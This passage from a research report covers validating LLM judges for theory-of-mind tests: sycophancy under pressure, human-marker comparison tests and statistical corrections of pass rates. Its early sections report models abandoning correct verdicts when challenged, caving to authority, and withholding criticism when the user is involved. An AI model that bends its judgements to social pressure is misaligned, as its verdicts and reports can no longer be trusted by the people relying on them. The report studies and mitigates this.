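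The question "Where will Bob look?" resembles the easy puzzles because the judge can point to the sentence in which Bob leaves the room. A question about what Alice thinks Bob thinks she knows requires several facts at once, so a judge may lose track and follow whoever sounds certain. Unsupported claims are harder to classify. The story does not settle whether Bob suspects Alice of jealousy, so a claim that he does resembles a claim about an unknowable quantity. Models differed widely on unknowable quantities, from never asserting the value they were pushed to accept to asserting it in 35.6% of conversations. A judge might resist an invented motive, but its results on false-belief tasks would not show whether it does.

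Questions about motives also tend to divide human markers, and in *Jagged Judges* verdicts were less stable on items where markers disagreed. On one set of two-way safety verdicts, the false claim about other reviewers changed 37.0% of verdicts where human markers had split and 26.6% where they had been unanimous. A coding scheme might help by giving the judge rules to check answers against. If a developer argues that the woman was grateful to the ferryman for preserving the immersion, the judge can cite the rule under which this answer fails.

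The closest evidence on judging people concerns their conduct. Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, showed seven models 200 online posts about personal conflicts, first as an account by an unnamed narrator and then as a message from the user. The models withheld 28% to 46% of their critical judgements when the narrator was the user. Some of that gap may have arisen because only the first version asked for an evaluation. The result is still a reason not to tell a judge that the person asking also wrote the answer.

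Researchers could directly test whether a judge gives in to pressure or responds to evidence, using answers that trained people have already marked. After the judge gave its verdict, they would challenge it, either by simply disagreeing or by quoting a relevant passage from the story. They would then count how often the judge abandoned right verdicts and corrected wrong ones under each kind of challenge.

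### Whether newer models yield less

Newer models probably resist pressure on questions with a clear answer. Wang (2026), in *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment*, cites a comparison of 22 models in which advanced models accepted an authoritative false claim on at most 11% of questions, while an older one accepted it on 80%. In Wang's own experiment, models estimated account balances from documents and were then challenged without new evidence. Six GPT-6 and Claude 5.5 models never lowered their estimates when the client's finance chief asked, and did so in only 10 of 538 trials when a senior partner or colleague asked.

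They gave way more often when the request sounded prudent. If the partner wanted a higher, more cautious figure, these models raised theirs in 25% of trials (2% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 50% for Claude Haiku 5.5), compared with 4% when a message only asked them to confirm it. Two models with downloadable weights, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.8 27B, lowered their estimates for the partner in nearly every trial. A request to mark more strictly might also sound prudent to a judge.

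A newer model can also be less firm than its predecessor. In *Jagged Judges*, GPT-5.2 kept 70% of its verdicts, while GPT-5.4 kept 59%. How firm a model looks can also depend on the questions. Claude Sonnet 5 almost never gave up a plain fact in Yang and colleagues' tests, but it adopted 78% of users' suggestions on Shapira and colleagues' harder questions, half of which it had first answered wrongly. A low sycophancy score on factual questions is therefore weak evidence of how easily a judge will be swayed on questions about motives.

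### Setting up a judge to limit the effect

The simplest precaution is to take each verdict from a fresh conversation and not argue with it. In the conversations run by Yang and colleagues, when models ended up holding an answer they had been pushed towards, they had first given it after a single push in 84% of cases. If somebody disputes a verdict, Kim and Khashabi's results support starting a new conversation with a prompt that sets out both positions without saying who holds which.

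The prompt should also leave out the desired result, earlier scores, the candidate's name and version, and other judges' verdicts. Judges on a panel should score separately, because a claim that other reviewers disagreed was the most effective of the scripted challenges. Telling the judge to ignore such information is not a dependable substitute for leaving it out. In tests by Kapetanovic and colleagues, a warning prevented the loss of accuracy on the business messages but did not reduce the shift in numerical scores. Step-by-step reasoning increased that shift.

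When a judge compares two answers, the developer should present them in both orders. Across the nine judges in *Jagged Judges*, swapping the order of two opposing arguments changed 1.9% to 6.4% of verdicts. The developer can treat a verdict that changes with the order as a tie or refer it to a person. The same method works for a disputed mark on a single answer, if the developer presents the arguments for a pass and for a fail in both orders.

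Disagreement between judges also helps to identify which verdicts are likely to change when challenged. How evenly the nine judges split before any challenge was a better predictor of these changes than repeating the prompt or swapping the arguments. When a panel divides over whether a motive has support in the story, a human check is more useful than another round of argument.

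## Checking a judge and correcting its scores

To find out how far to trust a judge, a developer can have people mark a few hundred of the answers that the judge marked. Comparing the marks shows how often the judge passes right answers and fails wrong ones, and the developer can use those two rates to correct the judge's reported pass rate. The rates must be measured on answers from the candidate being tested, because a judge can make more mistakes with one candidate than with another. In a small legal test from 2026, a judge did well enough to replace a human marker on answers written by people, but not on answers written by models. None of the studies behind these methods used a standard theory-of-mind test, so their figures are only a rough guide to how well a judge would do on one.

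### Drawing and marking a sample

The developer first has to settle the coding scheme, including whether an answer loses a mark for inventing a motive. The sample should then come from the candidates' own answers, because these contain the mistakes the judge will have to catch. Only a random sample shows how often each candidate is right, but it may contain few wrong answers. If a candidate is right 90% of the time, 100 random answers include about ten wrong ones. A judge that catches seven of those ten has an estimated specificity of 70%, but the true figure could be anywhere from about 40% to 90%.

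The developer can supplement the random sample with a separate set of answers to questions that are hard for the candidate. This set should include fluent answers that reach the wrong conclusion, since weak judges often pass them, and answers that put Bob at the box for an invented reason. Choosing the extra answers by the judge's verdicts would distort the estimates. For example, if the sample contained only answers that the judge had failed, the judge's specificity would look perfect.

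At least two people should then mark each answer independently, without seeing the judge's verdict or the candidate's name. The name can affect people's opinions. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), 162 people each worked with one of six models. Some had first read a description that overstated the model's ability, and others one that understated it. After three tasks, the first group still thought more highly of the model, although the description had made no difference to the quality of the work. These people were rating a model they had used, not marking answers with a coding scheme, but hiding the name does no harm.

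The next step is to measure how well the human markers agree before they resolve any disagreements. The developer can then calculate the judge's sensitivity and specificity separately for each candidate, with margins of error, and repeat this with a judge from another model family. As with the lists of beliefs, changing the judge can move every score by more than the gap between candidates.

### Whether a judge can replace a human marker

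No single value of kappa shows that a judge is good enough, because people don't agree perfectly either. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed comparing the judge with human markers one at a time. The test needs at least three markers and usually 50 to 100 answers. It works as follows:

1. Leave out one marker.
2. For each answer, count how many of the remaining markers agree with the judge, and how many agree with the marker left out.
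3. Calculate how often the judge did at least as well as that marker, and how often the marker did at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both.
4. Test whether the judge's share is higher than the marker's share minus an allowance for the cost of human work. The suggested allowance is 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled markers and 0.2 for experts.
5. Repeat this for every marker. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

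Suppose Ann, Ben and the judge fail the answer about jealousy, and Cal passes it. With Cal left out, the judge agrees with both remaining markers and Cal agrees with neither, so the judge wins. With Ann left out, the judge and Ann each agree with Ben and not with Cal, so they tie.

Six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, took the test on ten datasets of human annotations. The dataset closest to theory of mind contained experts' ratings of the emotional support chatbots gave to queer young people. Every model passed on sensitivity to the young person, but all failed on four of the ten aspects. Calderon and colleagues note that the aspects models struggled with often required more emotional intelligence or a better grasp of context.

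A judge can pass the test without being able to catch wrong answers. Suppose three experts agree on all of 100 answers, marking 90 correct and 10 wrong. A judge that marks everything correct does at least as well as any expert on 90% of the answers, while each expert does at least as well as the judge on 100%. The test allows a gap of 0.2 when the judge is compared with experts, so this judge passes with a gap of 0.10, even though its specificity is zero. Calderon and colleagues suggest a modification for collections where most answers get the same mark. Reporting specificity alongside the test result would also expose the problem.

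The test also requires the same people to mark all the answers, which is often impractical. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removed this requirement. It repeatedly draws a panel of at least three human marks for each answer, replaces one mark with the judge's, and compares agreement within the panel before and after. By default, the judge passes if the data show that the replacement increases disagreement by less than a tenth. About 100 answers were often sufficient.

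The team tried 18 judges on 20 collections of text, images, audio and video. The judges passed in 71 of the 201 combinations tested (35%) with a standard step-by-step prompt, and in 95 (47%) with the best prompt for each judge. Results depended mainly on the task, so a pass on one kind of question is weak evidence of a pass on another. Both tests treat human marks as the standard, so neither can reveal a mistake that the judge and the markers share.

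### Human-written and model-written answers

In *BenGER*, Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) applied the alternative annotator test to written solutions to German law cases. Marking these solutions is similar to marking reasoning about minds, because a fluent solution can leave out the step that connects the rule to the facts. Their main judge, GPT-5.4-mini, had an expert's reference solution and scored each answer on ten dimensions.

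Human markers checked the judge on 45 solutions to 15 cases. Each case had one solution by a person working alone, one by a person with AI help, and one by a model. Each solution received three reviews from a pool of five people who did not know who had written it. The expert who had created each case also marked its solutions.

The judge looked good overall. Its average score was within 0.01 points of the reviewers' average on a 100-point scale, and its kappa for passing or failing a solution was 0.60. The reviewers often disagreed with one another, and their highest and lowest scores for the same solution differed by 23.9 points on average.

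The team then took the case creator's mark as the standard and tested whether the judge came as close to it as each reviewer did. The judge won against three of the five reviewers on human-written solutions, a passing winning rate of 0.60, but against none on model-written solutions. When the standard was the other reviewers' marks, all six judges the team tried again had a lower winning rate on model-written solutions.

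The judge's failure on model-written solutions doesn't prove that it is unfit to mark models. There were only 15 of these solutions, so each reviewer marked about nine, and even a good judge will seldom show a statistically significant win on so few. The pass on human-written solutions is also uncertain, because the range for the winning rate against the reviewers ran from 0.15 to 0.95. The correlation between the judge's scores and the reviewers' is better evidence of a real drop, as it was 0.76 on human-written solutions and 0.64 on model-written ones.

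Bavaresco and colleagues had seen the same pattern in eleven older models, all of which agreed with people more about human-written text than about machine-generated text. The two kinds of text came from different tasks, which may explain some of the gap. Still, the results are another reason to doubt that the 92.8% agreement with human coders on the ferryman test would hold for explanations written by a model.

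### Correcting the pass rate

A judge's pass rate combines two groups of answers, the right answers that it passes and the wrong answers that it fails to catch. If *t* is the candidate's true pass rate, then

observed rate = *t* × sensitivity + (1 − *t*) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for *t* gives the correction:

*t* = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70 passes 80% of a candidate's answers. The true rate of correct answers is then (0.80 + 0.70 − 1) ÷ (0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.50 ÷ 0.65, or about 77%.

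The judge's errors can raise or lower a candidate's score. This judge would give 62.5% to a candidate that is right 50% of the time and about 92% to one that is right 95%. The real gap of 45 points shrinks to 29 because the judge's errors multiply every difference between candidates by 0.65, the denominator of the correction. Statisticians call this number Youden's *J*. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to whether answers are right.

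Epidemiologists have used the formula since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapted it to AI judges and added a confidence interval, a range that should contain the true rate in 95% of repetitions. The variance behind the interval is approximately

[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *t*)² × *b*(1 − *b*)/*w* + *t*² × *a*(1 − *a*)/*r*] ÷ *J*²

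Here *p* is the observed rate over *n* answers, *a* is the sensitivity measured on *r* right answers, and *b* is the specificity measured on *w* wrong ones. Having the judge mark more answers reduces only the first term, because the other two depend on how many answers people have marked. Dividing by *J*² enlarges the whole variance. A *J* of 0.65 makes the margin of error about one and a half times as wide, and a *J* of 0.2 makes it five times as wide.

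In simulations of a judge with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7, Lee and colleagues found that intervals based on the raw pass rate almost never contained the true rate, while their own intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

They also worked out how to divide the human marking between right and wrong answers. For the judge in the example, the best split of 200 human marks is about 124 right answers and 76 wrong ones, whereas a random sample would contain about 154 and 46. In this case, the best split reduces the margin only slightly, from 6.3 points to 6.0.

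### Combining many judge marks with a few human ones

*Prediction-powered inference* starts from the human marks and uses the judge to adjust for an unusually easy or hard sample. A refined version called PPI++ estimates the true pass rate as

human pass rate in the sample + weight × (judge's pass rate on all answers − judge's pass rate in the sample)

Suppose people pass 77% of 200 randomly chosen answers, while the judge passes 82% of them and 80% of all 10,000 answers. The sample was probably a little easier than the rest, so the estimate should be below 77%. The method multiplies the difference between the judge's two pass rates by a weight and adds the result to the human pass rate. A weight of 0 ignores the judge, and a weight of 1 gives the original version of the method. The best weight here is about 0.72, which gives 77 + 0.72 × (80 − 82), or 75.6%.

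The next table compares four ways to estimate a true pass rate of 77%. In this hypothetical example, the judge marks 10,000 answers with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70, and people mark a random sample of 200 of them.

| Method | Average estimate | Margin of error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw pass rate | 80% | ±0.8 |
| The 200 human marks alone | 77% | ±5.8 |
| Correction for sensitivity and specificity | 77% | ±6.3 |
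| PPI++ | 77% | ±4.3 |

The raw pass rate has the narrowest margin of error, but it is off by three points and the margin excludes the true value. The simple correction removes that error but does slightly worse than using the human marks alone.

Lee and colleagues calculated when the simple correction beats human marking alone. It works best for a candidate that is right half the time, but even then, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs both to be above about 85%. If both are 90%, the correction is better only for candidates that are right between about 17% and 83% of the time. In their tests on people's preferences between chatbots, no judge was good enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on another collection of chatbot answers.

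The simple correction is more useful when the human marks come from an earlier batch. If a candidate's accuracy has changed since then, prediction-powered inference will give a biased result, because it assumes that the human-marked answers are representative of the new ones. The simple correction stays unbiased as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity have not changed.

### How much human marking a judge can save

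In the example, PPI++ with 200 human marks gives an estimate as precise as about 370 human marks would give alone, which reduces the human marking needed by just under half. The reduction is limited even though the judge is right about 89% of the time and the candidate only 77%.

A weaker judge replaces less human marking. In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved that if a judge is no more accurate than the candidate, no correction method can cut the number of human marks needed by more than half. In their experiments, the reduction was even smaller.

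With unlimited judge marks, the share of human marks that PPI++ saves is the square of the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. If the candidate and the judge are each right 80% of the time, the most useful judge with that accuracy would fail every wrong answer and a quarter of the right ones. The squared correlation is then 0.375, so a developer who needed 100 human marks would still need about 63. As the two accuracies rise together towards 100%, the saving approaches half but never reaches it.

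This matters most for the newest models, since a developer may have no judge that is better than the candidate. Both will be nearly perfect on the standard false-belief question, where an answer key is enough. But a judge may be no better than the candidate at telling which motives the story supports, so people will have to do much of that marking.

### Comparing candidates

A correction that works for one candidate can rank two candidates incorrectly. Suppose that a judge catches every answer that says Bob will go to the basket, but only half of the answers that invent a motive. It passes 95% of right answers. Two candidates are both right 70% of the time but make different mistakes.

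| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that name the basket | 70% | 20% |
| Wrong answers with an invented motive | 30% | 80% |
| Judge's specificity | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| True pass rate | 70% | 70% |
| Pass rate that the judge reports | 71% | 78.5% |

B appears 7.5 points better than A only because its mistakes are harder for the judge to catch. Marking more answers would make this false result look more certain. Correcting each candidate's score with its own specificity brings both back to 70%. If both scores are corrected with the average specificity, 0.725, A gets about 64% and B about 76%. The false gap grows to 11 points because the correction divides the original 7.5 points by a *J* of 0.675.

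Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real example in answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 12B's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's. With Mistral Large as judge, *J* was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's.

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw pass rates | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
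| One correction for both candidates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| A separate correction for each | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ with separate samples | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The raw scores and the shared correction both put the wrong model ahead, with intervals that exclude a tie. Separate corrections removed that false certainty but gave an interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ put the right model ahead but overstated its lead. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, produced the same pattern, including a much lower *J* for the older model from its own family.

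Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and *J* for each candidate, and the difference in *J* between candidates. A clear difference is a reason not to apply the same correction to every candidate, but finding no clear difference is not enough to justify doing so. On mathematics questions, where the two models were nearly equal in accuracy and the difference in *J* was not statistically significant, the shared correction still produced a false lead of 6 to 9 points. When *J* is low, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of looking for a method that gives a better result.

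A judge's specificity depends on the kind of mistake, so it also helps to measure specificity separately for wrong locations, wrong reasons and invented motives. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a statistical method that includes the judge's error rates in the estimate and can let those rates vary between kinds of output. The human markers would still need to find enough examples of each kind.

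### Checks that need few or no human marks

The easiest check is to run the judge several times on the same answers, which shows how much its verdicts vary by chance. Rewording its instructions is a slightly better test because it shows whether the verdicts depend on the prompt's wording. Both checks measure consistency, so neither shows whether the verdicts are right.

Some developers also borrow statistics from educational testing that need only one set of marks. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) examined one called KR-20, which measures how consistently the items on a test or checklist rank the answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked each of 180 short science answers for ten points. Zhu constructed the answers and so knew the correct verdict on every point. KR-20 was 0.5223 for Claude's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones, so a reader who took 0.52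 as the judge's reliability would rate a perfect judge just as low.

KR-20 depends mostly on how much the answers differ in quality. In simulations, Zhu kept the judge's error rate at 4.72% and changed only how much the answers varied in quality, and KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68. A developer could therefore raise KR-20 without improving the judge by adding some very good and very bad answers.

In the same experiment, when an answer lacked a point from the checklist, Zhu often planted a sentence about the same topic that made a different claim. Claude wrongly accepted 10.4% of the missing points but wrongly rejected only 0.1% of those present, so it was clearly too lenient. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so a developer can see which lines to rewrite.

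A similar test for theory of mind would pair a correct answer about Bob with a copy that adds, without support from the story, that he suspects Alice. If the judge passes both, it misses at least that kind of unsupported claim. A judge that catches the planted claims may still miss the candidate's own inventions, because those may fit the story better. Planted errors also don't show how often the candidate invents motives.

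Agreement among judges can't replace human marks either, because judges can share a bias. The six judges in the legal study ranked the twelve candidate models almost identically, with rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.97 against the main judge. But only two passed the replacement test on human-written solutions, and all six did worse on model-written ones.

DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, 2026) combined several such checks into a procedure for choosing judges before experts mark anything. They look for missing or constant scores, compare inexpensive judges with leading commercial ones, test for favouritism, and check whether the preferred candidate changes with the judge. They tried the procedure on a small model that coaches dental hygiene students.

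It found that some of one candidate's answers had been cut off, which affected the comparison, and that one commercial judge flagged statements as invented when no other judge did. These may have been false alarms, or that judge may have been the only one to catch real errors, and only an expert could tell which.

The rule for keeping a judge is also lenient. It keeps a judge on a measure unless the judge's agreement with the commercial judges differs detectably from their agreement with each other, and real differences are hard to detect in a small sample. DeShong and colleagues present the procedure as a way to save experts' time, not to replace them, and had not yet compared the judges with experts, which is the final stage.

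### When human markers disagree

Suppose three people grade the claim that Alice moved the ball to trick Bob. Two fail it as unsupported, and the third passes it because she waited until he had left. A majority vote would record only a fail, so a judge that passed the claim would be marked wrong even though one of the three people agreed with it. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) reports that the usual practice of reducing human ratings to one correct label can lead developers to choose a judge that performs up to 34% worse than one chosen by other methods.

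The markers should first work out why they disagree. If one overlooked a sentence, that person can correct the mark. If the coding scheme doesn't cover the case, the developer can add a rule and have everyone mark the affected answers again. The storyteller's account settles the right answer to the ferryman question, but nobody can check what Alice really wanted in an invented story unless the author wrote it down.

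Some disagreements will remain because the story leaves the matter open. The developer can then accept either verdict from the judge, add a category for claims the story does not settle, or leave these answers out of the pass rate and report how many there were. In all these cases, each person's original mark is worth keeping.

An overall agreement figure can hide how often human raters disagree. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) re-examined human ratings of software texts, including short messages in which programmers describe a change to their code. Six people rated how well each message explained the reason for the change, and all six gave the same score for only 21% of the messages. The researchers recommend grouping items by how much people agree on them and reporting the judge's results for each group.

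Within each group, the fair comparison is between the judge and a person whose scores did not help set the standard. A judge's agreement with the median of several human scores usually looks better than two people's agreement with each other, because taking the median removes some of the noise. By the fairer comparison, the best judge from each of three earlier studies, including GPT-4 and GPT-4-turbo, agreed with the human ratings less well than a person did.

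On disputed answers, even this comparison can make a judge look better than people when it is not. Suppose a researcher selects only answers that Ann passed and Ben failed, or the reverse. Ann and Ben agree on none of them, but anyone else who marks pass or fail must agree with one of the two on each answer, so their rates of agreement with Ann and with Ben average 50%. Even marks assigned by coin toss would match Ann's and Ben's more often than Ann's and Ben's match each other. When He and colleagues put a human rater in the judge's place on disputed code summaries, the rater showed the same apparent advantage. One remedy is to have one group of people identify the disputed answers and a second group mark them for the comparison.

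Markers may also disagree because they come from different groups, for example if markers from one culture read a silence as anger and those from another read it as respect. A judge can pass a test against the whole pool and still match a smaller group poorly, so Omar and colleagues suggest running the test separately for each group. They also advise against using their test if agreement among the human markers is below 0.2 on Krippendorff's alpha. At that level, the markers agree too little for a judge to reproduce their judgments, and the developer should revise the question or the coding scheme before trying another judge.
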